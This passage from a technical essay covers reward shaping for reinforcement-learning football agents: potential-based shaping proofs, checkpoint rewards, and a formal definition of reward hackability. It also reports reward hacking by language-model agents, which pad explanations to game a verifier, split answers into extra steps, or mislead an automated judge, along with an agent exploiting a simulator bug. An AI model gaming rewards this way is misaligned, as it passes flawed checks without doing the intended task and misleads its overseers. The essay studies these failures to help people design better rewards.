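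With γ = 0.993, the forward step earns 0.993 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.0972 and the backward step earns 0.993 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1021. Discounting the second step by γ gives a total of −0.0042. A player who stands still in the first zone for two steps gets the same total, because the shaping reward is slightly negative for staying in a state with a positive potential. Going back and forth therefore earns no more than standing still.

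The same cancellation happens on any route. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when play arrives, and once with a minus sign, when play leaves. Only the two ends survive, so for an episode of N steps

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping with potential energy in physics. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path. The bicycle could profit from circling because it earned a bonus for moving toward the goal and lost nothing for moving away. In Klassen's four-position version of that problem, a potential that rises by 3 per position adds 3 to the reward for each forward move and subtracts 3 for each backward move. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

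### What can go wrong with other bonuses

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which the course notes *Inverse RL* state exactly. If a bonus is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) uses a three-state example, a choice between a direct route and a detour, to prove that a bonus can change the best policy if it does not come from a potential function. In a football version, a defender can pass straight to the striker or go through the winger, and each completed pass earns a bonus of 0.05. The direct route earns 0.05 and the detour 0.10, although both end with the striker on the ball in the same place. No potential function could produce that difference.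 If the direct pass is really better by 0.025 goals, perhaps because it is quicker, the bonus makes the detour better by 0.025.

The converse shows only that, for every bonus of another form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. That task may not be football under the simulator's rules. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes the same reservation, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", where an MDP is the standard mathematical model of such a task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

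A designer who knows only which moves are possible still can't be sure that another kind of bonus is safe. The original proof of the converse allowed for any transition, including a player moving instantly across the pitch. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions might lead to each.

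### When the episode ends

The shaped return has a leftover term, γᴺΦ(last state), which depends on how the agent played. This term vanishes in a discounted task that never ends, but it can remain in practice attacks and matches because they end.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that when final states have nonzero potential, a shaping bonus can change the best policy even if it has the right formula at every step. In one example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

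The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. If losing the ball ends the episode, an attacker who dribbles to a spot with a potential of 0.9 and loses the ball there receives a shaping reward of −0.9 on the last step. Grześ applies the rule to time limits as well. If a match stops after 3,000 steps with the ball in midfield, that position has a potential of zero on the last step but keeps its usual potential earlier in the match.

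The rule also applies to a constant penalty at every step, which a designer might add to encourage quick attacks. This penalty is equivalent to a constant potential, so it does not change the best policy in an endless discounted task. But in a practice scenario that stops when the attackers lose the ball, it gives a struggling attacker a reason to lose the ball sooner.

### How close the checkpoint reward comes

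This analysis of the checkpoint reward is a new calculation from the published rule, not a result from the literature. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of zones the team has collected. Φ starts at zero, rises by 0.1 with each new zone, and jumps to 1 with the first goal, because the team then receives all the outstanding bonuses. Every checkpoint bonus therefore equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the checkpoint reward matches the potential-based formula until the final whistle. A potential-based bonus would then subtract the potential Φ, but the checkpoint reward does not. The team therefore keeps an amount that depends on how it played, so the theorem no longer applies.

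Taking back the checkpoint bonuses at the end of the episode would fix this distortion. In the earlier example, the checkpoint reward favoured dribbling first, with a 10% chance of scoring, over shooting now, with a 30% chance. If the attacker has to return every bonus, including the 0.5 already earned, shooting is worth −0.20 and dribbling −0.40. Shooting is then better by 0.20, the same margin as with goals alone.

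Discounting adds a second discrepancy. The safe formula is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the checkpoint reward exceeds it by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With γ = 0.993, a team that has collected all ten zones in effect receives an extra 0.007 per step for the rest of the match. This surplus doesn't depend on what the team does next, so it gives the team no reason to hold the ball, but it does encourage collecting the zones early because the surplus then starts sooner.

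The matched possession bonus has the same flaw on a smaller scale. Its surplus creates the small incentive to delay losing the ball.

A fully corrected checkpoint reward would use the discounted formula and a final potential of zero, but it might be awkward to learn from. Once a team had collected all ten zones, it would receive a shaping reward of −0.007 at every step, whatever it did. If it collected them all in the first ten seconds, the undiscounted penalties would total about 20 points by full time.

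*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, reports a related difficulty in robotics. When they trained a simulated humanoid to run, the discount factor in the bonus could make learning unstable. They set it to 1 in the bonus but kept it at 0.99 for the return. Training became faster and more stable, but the bonus was no longer strictly guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. It now had the same surplus per step as the checkpoint reward, (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

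### How many goals the checkpoint reward can cost

Without discounting, there is a simple limit on the damage. Let J be a policy's average goal difference and B its average bonus total. Let G be the policy with the best goal difference, S the policy with the best shaped return, and p the probability that G scores at least once in a match. Then:

1. J(S) + B(S) ≥ J(G) + B(G), because S has the best shaped return.
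2. J(G) − J(S) ≤ B(S) − B(G), by rearranging.
3. J(G) − J(S) ≤ 1 − p, because B(S) is at most 1, and B(G) is at least p, since a team that scores always ends with the full bonus of 1.

So a team that plays optimally for the shaped return does at most 1 − p goals per match worse than one that plays optimally for goals. The table shows what this bound implies if goals arrive independently at a steady rate.

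| Average goals per match under the goal-optimal policy | Chance of scoring at least once | Most the bonus can cost, in goals per match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.74 |
| 1.25 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The bonus is almost harmless for a strong team, because the team will collect the full bonus of 1 by scoring anyway and gains nothing by chasing checkpoints. A team can be this strong against the easy bot. IMPALA's agents beat it by almost 13 goals a match, so the best possible policy must do at least as well.

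The limit allows a substantial loss for a weak team, meaning one for which even the best policy rarely scores because the opponent is too good. A beginner that could learn to score freely isn't weak in this sense. The row with 1.25 goals roughly corresponds to a match between equals in real football, and there the bonus could lose the team more than a quarter of a goal.

The damage can come close to the limit. In the earlier example, one team always drew 0–0 from its own half and the other reached all ten zones but usually lost 0–1. If those were the only two policies available, the second would have the higher shaped return despite doing worse by 0.9 goals per match, where the limit is 1. In the shooting example, the actual loss is 0.2 and the limit is 0.7. The limit is generally looser for single practice attacks than for full matches, because even a good attack often fails.

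Discounting weakens the result. The same three lines show that the loss, measured in goals discounted from kick-off, is at most 1 minus the average of γᵀ, where T is the step of G's first goal. If G always scores its first goal 30 seconds after kick-off, this limit is 0.26 at γ = 0.999 but 0.88 at γ = 0.993, which guarantees little.

### A better or worse starting point

All these results compare the best policies for two rewards. They don't show whether an agent will find either policy in the training time available.

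Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explains what potential-based shaping does during learning. It considers Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, the agent moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The size of the correction depends on the error

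r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

One such agent starts with zeros in its table and receives the potential-based bonus. Another gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. After the same first step, both agents' errors include γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first because of the bonus and the second because of its starting values. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the same argument applies to every later step.

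The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions will behave identically with either table. A potential-based bonus amounts to a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best play, because the agent then has to look only one step ahead. Lu and colleagues point out that calculating this value requires already knowing how the environment works, so designers have to approximate it. A good approximation can save a lot of training time. In football, expected possession value is an attempt to estimate something similar.

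Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, when an agent has to reach a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the task. In predictable environments, optimistic estimates keep that growth much slower.

Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged to potentials that change during training, for instance because a program is still learning them. The bonus must use each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values no longer holds in this case, because values set before training can't include later changes to the potential.

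Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning with a table and several closely related algorithms. Most of the football agents described so far use neural networks, in which correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, so the equivalence is only a rough guide for them. Rewarding changes in value also doesn't ensure a useful bonus, as the expected-threat experiment by Ma and colleagues showed.

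For a running robot, Jeon and colleagues trained ten agents with potential-based bonuses, ten with ordinary bonuses and ten with neither. The benefit was again modest, with the potential-based bonuses speeding up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune, because their exact size mattered much less.

### Several learning agents

When several agents are learning, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

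Potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria because, if every other player's policy stays fixed, the remaining player faces a single-agent task and the original theorem applies. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof in 2011, and the same year Lu and colleagues independently published a more general one. Their proof allows each player to have its own potential function, so a coach could give defenders and forwards different bonuses. Lu and colleagues also proved the converse for games.

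But a game can have several equilibria, and some are much better than others. Devlin gives an example in which two players share the reward. The first player can choose a safe branch worth 5, or a risky branch in which both players then pick one of two actions. They get 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching in the risky branch is an equilibrium. Playing safe can be one too, if the second player is so unpredictable that the first would do worse on average by taking the risk.

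A potential that favours the safe branch leaves both equilibria in place, but it may keep the players from practising the risky branch together, so they settle for a payoff of 5 instead of 10. For a single agent, a bad potential in theory only delays learning, but with several agents it can also change the policies they end up with.

The rule about final states matters here too. In a version of the same game, Grześ gives a large potential to the final state in which the players fail to match. Failing to match then becomes an equilibrium, which it wasn't in the original game.

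### Experiments with keepers and takers

The best evidence from football comes from KeepAway, a practice game in the RoboCup simulator in which the keepers try to hold the ball while a smaller team, the takers, tries to win it. *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011) reports that potential-based bonuses changed both the team's learning time and its final performance. Devlin's thesis gives fuller results, with 30 repetitions of each experiment.

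In one experiment, three keepers learned where to run when they didn't have the ball, against two takers that followed a fixed program. The potential was the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to the other two, so the bonus encouraged the keepers to spread out. In the other experiments, two to four takers learned when to tackle and when to mark an opponent, against keepers that followed a fixed program. A similar bonus encouraged the takers to spread out. The table compares teams with and without the bonus late in training.

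| Learning team | Pitch | Result with the bonus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keepers, first description of the game | 20 × 20 m | Better | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 keepers, second description | 20 × 20 m | Possibly better | 0.07 |
| 2 takers | 20 × 20 m and 30 × 30 m | No clear difference | Above 0.2 |
| 2 takers | 40 × 40 m | Worse | Below 0.005 |
| 2 takers | 50 × 50 m | No clear difference | Above 0.1 |
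| 3 takers | 40 × 40 m | Better | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 takers | 50 × 50 m | Better | Below 0.03 |
| 4 takers | 40 × 40 m | Better | 0.007 |
| 4 takers | 50 × 50 m | Better | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the bonus had no effect. The two keeper experiments differed in how the program described the game to the players. Devlin calls both improvements significant, but 0.07 is above the usual threshold for significance, 0.05.

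On the smallest pitch, the takers had little room to improve. Even without a bonus, they won the ball in 4.8 seconds on average, while takers that followed a standard hand-written program needed about 15 seconds.

On the 40-metre pitch, the two takers with the bonus began with a clear advantage over those without it. The groups were level after two hours of training, and after eight hours the takers without the bonus were ahead. On the 50-metre pitch, the same bonus gave a large early advantage that lasted about eight hours. The takers without it then caught up but never moved ahead. A potential that suits one pitch can evidently hurt a team's learning on another.

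Devlin also tested a bonus that encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark. Its potential depended on the player's action as well as the state, which requires a slightly different formula. The bonus worked reasonably well for two takers on the largest pitch but less well for bigger teams. When there were several markers, they kept switching between opponents, because the bonus did not encourage players to stay with the same opponent.

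Devlin attributes the different final results to teams settling on different joint policies. That fits the theory, but the experiments can't confirm that the teams had reached equilibria. The players still made occasional random moves and used approximate value estimates, so some teams may have been stuck or still improving. The theorem also requires the final potential to be zero, and if it wasn't zero, the bonus itself could have favoured different play.

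Teammates had essentially the same goal and their opponents never changed, so the best joint policy should have been the same with or without a correctly applied bonus. Any group that finished clearly behind the other had therefore not found that policy. The group with the bonus finished behind on the 40-metre pitch but ahead in most of the experiments with larger teams.

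## When a shaped reward counts as misspecified

The checkpoint reward can give a higher return to a team with a worse goal difference. Any such wrong ranking makes the reward misspecified if it is meant to define the task, but if it is only meant to help the agent learn, a wrong ranking matters only when it makes the trained agent play worse.

### Specification or teaching aid

Suppose first that the training reward is the specification. The training algorithm has no other information about what the designers want, and it moves towards whatever earns more reward. Nobody can reliably predict how far it will get or which policies it will pass through. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) therefore make no assumptions about the route that training takes. They ask only whether the reward ranks any policies in the wrong order. If a designer relies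 on the algorithm being too weak to find such an error, a better algorithm, a larger network or a longer run could still find it later.

Some developers of language-model agents follow this reasoning. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes agents that use software tools while talking to a user. The agents earn a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise, partly so that they can't collect reward for the format of their tool calls. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom", and that accurate step-by-step rewards require expertise and careful annotation.

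If a shaped reward is only a training aid, ranking some policies wrongly is weak evidence that it is misspecified. The designers will use the policy and discard the reward, so the fair test is how many goals the finished agent scores and concedes. By that test, the checkpoint reward did well for PPO and IMPALA in Google's benchmark, while some five-a-side teams trained only on goals kept the ball and never attacked. Language-model agents can get stuck in a similar way. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent with no bonus for calling tools ran into errors when it tried to write code, and it soon stopped coding and reasoned only in words.

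Treating the reward as the specification is a strict test. Even the goal-only reward fails it if the real objective is to win, because win rate and goal difference can rank policies differently. A designer who rejected every reward with a wrong ranking would have to train on match results alone, which give even less feedback than goals. Judging a reward by the trained agent's results has a different weakness, because it evaluates that agent rather than the reward. The conclusion may not hold against a stronger opponent, or for the same agent after another 100 million training steps.

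### Hackability

Skalse and colleagues turned the strict view into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its average return under another. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as an opposite ranking.

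In an example from the paper, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A training reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never gives a worse combination a higher reward than a better one. A training reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot then gets a higher reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

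Even the harmless simplification fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the simplified reward and always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, although the kitchen policy is worth twice as much under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. A set is open if every small enough change to the action probabilities of one of its policies produces another policy in the set. The policies that give every action some positive probability form an open set.

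The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Policies with equal return under one reward therefore lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards cross at some policy, there is a wedge between them where nearby policies are better than it under one reward and worse under the other. An open set always includes part of such a wedge. The rewards can avoid disagreeing only if their surfaces coincide and return increases in the same direction, in which case they rank every policy identically.

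Potential-based bonuses with a final potential of zero pass this test, because they shift every policy's return by the same amount. Most other bonuses fail it, even when only good policies are compared, because the theorem also applies to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return.

The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. To apply it to the checkpoint reward, the state would have to include the number of zones collected. But one pair of policies is enough to show that the checkpoint reward is hackable.

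### Two policies in the wrong order

Suppose the opponents never score and rewards are not discounted. Policy A takes the ball into the last zone in every match but never scores. Policy B scores one goal in 30% of matches and never enters the opponent's half in the others. Policy C takes the ball into the last zone in every match and scores one goal in 30% of them.

| Policy | Average goal difference | Average bonus total | Shaped return |
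|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

B has the better goal difference and A has the higher shaped return, so the checkpoint reward is hackable with respect to goals.

This doesn't show that training will produce A. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and concede that their definition is arguably too strict. An agent trained on the shaped return can also move from A to C, which raises its return by 0.3. Once a team reliably collects all ten bonuses, it can earn more only by improving its goal difference, so the two rewards then rank its options identically. A team that gets the ball close to goal in every match also has far more chances to learn to shoot than one that stays in its own half.

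Training could still end at A if the agent never discovers how to score, which may be what happened to the QMIX agents that never got a shot past a single opponent. It could also end there if C is impossible. Perhaps this opponent defends so well that a team pushing forward never scores, while a cautious team sometimes scores on the counter-attack. A might then be the best policy under the shaped return, and a better algorithm would find A more reliably.

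The bonus total is always between 0 and 1, so it can reverse the order of two policies only if their average goal differences are less than one goal apart. This limit matters for a less strict definition of hackable rewards by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. The definition covers training rewards that are correlated with the true reward, as the checkpoint reward should be, because goals count in both. Such a reward is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than a chosen reference policy.

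The agents that Kurach and colleagues trained on goals alone are a natural reference, and the published averages are enough to make the comparison. Against the hard bot, the best agent in the benchmark had an average goal difference of 3.15. The best policy for the shaped return can be at most one goal worse, so it must average at least 2.15, while the best goal-only agent averaged 0.27. For the medium bot, the same calculation gives at least 4.54, compared with 2.01 for the best goal-only agent. For the easy bot, it gives at least 11.83, compared with 8.16. So without discounting, the checkpoint reward is hackable under the strict definition but not under this one.

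### When a wrong ranking does damage

A smaller bonus creates fewer wrong rankings. If the maximum total bonus were w instead of 1, policy A would earn w and policy B would earn 0.3 × (1 + w), so A would rank higher only if w were above about 0.43. No positive value of w rules out wrong rankings, because A would still outrank a policy that scored rarely enough. A very small bonus also may not help the agent learn.

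The strength of the training algorithm matters too. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes and scored every agent on both the flawed reward and the intended one. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

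For five of the nine flawed rewards, optimising harder made the intended reward fall. In four of those cases the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the intended objective was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the motorway, while those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. The flawed and intended rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a high correlation does not rule out reward hacking.

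These results don't transfer directly to football. Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew were flawed, and none was a limited bonus for progress. Some of their labels are also debatable. In the insulin task, the "flawed" reward is the patient's health risk and the "true" one is the expected cost of treatment, so the larger networks did worse on the "true" reward because they gave more insulin to reduce the risk. For the checkpoint reward, a stronger algorithm may reduce the problem wherever goals are within reach, because the bonus hardly affects the choices of a team that nearly always scores.

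Whether a reward seems misspecified can also depend on when training stops. In Riverraid, the intended reward rose at first and then fell as training on the flawed reward continued. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, describes a run in which the training score stood at about 0.50 by step 1,000, but the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected the limit on answer length and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so they blamed the reward. Stopping early can also make a helpful reward look harmful. With the checkpoint reward, IMPALA did worse at first than without it, but later took a large lead.

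A reward can also ruin training even when its best policy is what the designer wants. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The agents had artificial "needs", such as seeing new places, and received a bonus for reducing them. This bonus was the change in a score, much like potential-based shaping, and totalled at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all the needs. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some way of completing the task was worth more than 0.75, so an ideal agent would still complete it.

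PPO did not find that policy. With the extra action, agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and most of the failed agents still chose their actions almost at random. In a follow-up, agents solved the task in every run when each use of the action carried a penalty of 0.1. Checking the trained agents revealed the original failure, which checking only the best policy would have missed. The checkpoint reward has no reset button, but the humanoid robots had a similar problem. They learned to stand still even though their best policy under the shaped reward was to play football.

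### Step rewards for language-model agents

A language-model agent may take dozens of actions on a website before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Its developers, like designers of football agents, must therefore choose whether to reward intermediate steps, and many do.

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward similar to the checkpoint reward. A language model splits each task into milestones, typically four. If the task is to ask for advice about running shoes in a forum, the milestones are to find the forum, start a post, write it and submit it. A second network learns to estimate progress towards the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent receives a bonus proportional to the change in this estimate at each step. Unlike the football version, the bonus is negative when the estimate falls.

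The milestones were an imperfect guide to success in a validation test, where about 79% of attempts that completed all of them succeeded and about 40% of successful attempts had not completed them all. Wang and colleagues also note that their bonus could change which policy is best, partly because it omits the discount factor. The bonus still improved performance. Their agent completed 43.0% of 165 web tasks, compared with 35.1% for an existing method that started from the same model and had the same training budget. On a broader set of 812 tasks, it completed 30.4%, compared with 24.0% for the existing method, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Without the bonus, their method stalled at about 35%.

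They also varied the weight of the bonus in a smaller experiment:

| Weight of the bonus | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

A moderate bonus did best, and Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at larger weights to agents pursuing milestones at the expense of the task. The percentages fit a test of 165 tasks. If so, the best setting completed only nine more tasks than no bonus, which could easily be chance. The 18-task gap between the best weight and the largest is less likely to be chance.

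*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) limits its bonus for a similar reason. Its programming agents receive +1 or −1 for the outcome and at most 0.5 for completing a stage of the work. An automated judge decides whether some stages are complete. An agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times, so the paper also penalises pointless repetition.

Step rewards have led to similarly odd behaviour outside football. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split their answers into more and more steps when the average score of the steps counted towards the reward. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to answer with "Thank you." or nothing at all, because the program that scored each step had no information about whether another would follow. *OpenReward* (2025) found that agents searched for too little evidence when only the final judgement was rewarded,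 and too much when they could also earn a bonus for using tools even if the judgement was wrong.

The clearest measurements come from Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a small language model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked an action. The program used ten features, such as the user's role, so the researchers could calculate exactly which ones had affected the decision. With a reward based on that calculation, the model's average score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871.

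A flawed version of the reward checked only whether the listed features were enough to settle the decision. Listing extra features could never lower this reward, so the model added unnecessary ones to its explanations, in one case naming eight when three were enough. Its score on the flawed reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The flawed reward did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied, and the damage was statistically clear in only seven.

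Arunkumar and colleagues had also tested each reward before training, by measuring how often it ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The reward that led to padding did so 21% of the time. Rewards that merely confused similar features did so 3% to 5% of the time and caused no clear harm. This partly supports the strict view, since wrong rankings did predict trouble, but a few were tolerable. A reward for the decision alone failed differently. It ranked the worse explanation higher half the time, yet the model didn't exploit it. Nearly every answer earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

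A similar test of a football bonus would have to compare policies over many episodes. In a practice scenario, a goal always earns more than a failed attack, so comparing single attacks would never show the checkpoint reward ranking a failure above a goal. The errors appear only in the averages, for example when an attacker passes up a good shot to collect the remaining zones.

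## Methods that use bonuses without making them the final objective

A bonus that sometimes ranks policies in the wrong order is much less risky if designers still use goals and wins to choose which agent to keep. Some designers make bonuses too small to outweigh a goal, switch them off partway through training, or adjust their size based on match results. Others start with easier tasks so that the agent needs fewer bonuses, or have a language model write and revise the reward.

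### Ranking the objectives

Andre and Teller ranked their objectives when they evolved a team for the 1998 RoboCup competition. They gave each team a score for every game, where lower was better. They scaled the score's six parts so that each would outweigh all the less important ones combined.

| Part, from least to most important | What improves the score | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Moving closer to the ball | 1/1000 |
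| Kicking | Kicking the ball when it is within reach | 1/100 |
| Territory | Keeping the ball out of the team's own half | 1/10 |
| Being "alive" | Turning and running forward at least once | 0.1 to 1 |
| Goals | 1 point off for each goal scored | 1 to 10 |
| Result | 10 points for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a defeat | 10 to 40 |

The small bonuses for nearness, kicking and territory help to distinguish between teams that can't yet score. Once a team can score, one goal outweighs everything it could gain from these bonuses combined.

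Lower scores are better in this ranking, so a team that lost 11–12 would rank slightly higher, with 29, than one that drew 0–0, with 30. The score also ignores goals conceded, except through the result, so a 2–8 defeat (38) ranks above a 0–1 defeat (40). This favours losing teams that attack, which may help beginners, but it isn't the same objective as goal difference.

Each team also had to pass easier tests before it could play harder games. It first had to score on an empty pitch within 30 seconds. It then played against "kicking posts", players who stood still and kicked away any ball that came close, and next against the 1997 champions. A team that scored against the champions went on to play three games against other successful teams. Any team that failed a test received the worst possible score for the games it missed.

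At the competition, the team won one match, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams finished above it. It drew with the winner of its group with the help of an offside trap that had evolved in games against the 1997 champions. Nothing in the scoring list rewarded an offside trap, so the ranking allowed tactics that the designers hadn't specified. But three matches are weak evidence of the team's strength, and Andre and Teller report no comparison with teams evolved without the smaller parts.

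Ranking suits evolution because choosing between two whole teams requires only knowing which ranks higher, so a lead of 0.001 can decide the choice just as a lead of 10 can. The empty pitch also helps, because no opponent adds random goals to the score.

Algorithms such as PPO learn from the size of each reward, so random variation in goals can easily hide the effect of a tiny bonus. Suppose a beginner agent concedes about one goal a match, with a standard deviation of one goal. Judging by match totals, detecting an improvement of 0.1 in average reward would take about 400 matches, but detecting an improvement of 0.001 would take about four million. A bonus small enough never to outweigh goals may therefore be too small for the agent to learn from.

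One partial remedy is to estimate the value of different groups of rewards separately. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) does this to make training more stable. However, its overall reward is still a weighted sum, so enough of a minor reward can outweigh a major one.

### Switching the bonus off

Song and colleagues use bonuses to start training and then continue with rewards for goals alone. In the first phase, they train a policy against the built-in bot and add it to a pool of opponents. They then start a new policy from the previous one, train it against a mixture of opponents from the pool, and repeat. Running this process with different bonuses produces teams with different styles, such as pressing or passing.

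In the second phase, the researchers pick one policy as the main agent and train it against the pool. They also train "exploiters" solely to beat the main agent, and add them to the pool so that the main agent has to fix its weaknesses. This phase rewards only goals, because the researchers want no other constraint on how the agents play.

Agents evidently don't need a passing bonus to pass well at this stage. Two of the five-a-side policies that Song and colleagues released began as exploiters that had learned to pass well. The researchers then made them main agents to improve their passing further. But another main agent, named "GKBug", learned to distract the opposing goalkeeper to score easily. The built-in program controls the goalkeepers, so the agent had probably found a weakness in the simulator. Removing the bonuses doesn't prevent this kind of exploit, since the goals still count.

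It is hard to tell how much the switch to goals achieved, because Song and colleagues may have removed bad habits from the first phase themselves. They say that they sometimes adjusted an agent to stop particularly bad behaviour and chose by hand which policies to continue with, so others may not be able to reproduce the whole process.

A gentler approach is to fade the bonus out. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to play four one-against-one games, including a penalty shootout. A kicker that can't walk will almost never score, so they began with rewards for basic movement and gradually replaced them with the reward for winning:

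training reward = α × movement reward + (1 − α) × competition reward

The agent receives the competition reward only at the end of the game. The weight α on the movement rewards falls linearly to 0, typically over the first 10–15% of training.

This formula also reduces the competition reward early in training, which would make a checkpoint bonus more misleading. For the attacker in the earlier practice example, who still has five zones to collect, collecting them is worth more than any shot with less than an 82% chance of scoring when α is 0.9. That threshold falls to 33% when α is 0.5 and to 5% when α is 0.1. If the designer kept goals at full weight and faded only the bonus, the threshold would never exceed 33%.

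Bansal and colleagues kept two other bonuses throughout. A defender who stopped the penalty earned 1,000, plus 500 for touching the ball and 500 for still being on its feet at the end. A defender who conceded lost 1,000. The bonuses were added to make the defending look more realistic, but they could also reduce the number of saves. For example, a defender might touch the ball on every save and be able to stop 80% of shots by diving or 70% by staying upright. Diving would then earn 1,000 on average and staying upright would earn 1,100, so the rewards would favor staying upright even though it lets in more goals.

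Whether a bad habit persists after the bonus is removed depends partly on how often the agent still tries something else. If an attacker shoots early in one attack out of 1,000, and an attack lasts 100 steps, it will make 40 early shots in about four million steps, which should be enough for it to start learning that early shots score more often. If it shoots early in one attack out of a million, making 40 early shots will take about four billion steps. Designers can reduce this risk by encouraging varied play when they remove the bonus.

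Early shaping doesn't have to limit the final level of play. The Generals.io agent later trained for a long time on wins and losses alone and reached superhuman strength. But this hasn't been tested directly in football. A direct test would compare the shots agents choose before and after the bonus is removed with the shots chosen by agents that never had it.

### Letting match results set the weights

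*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* trains players with bonuses, but match results determine how much each bonus counts. Each humanoid has 56 controllable joints and plays in 45-second, two-a-side matches. The true objective is the match result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat.

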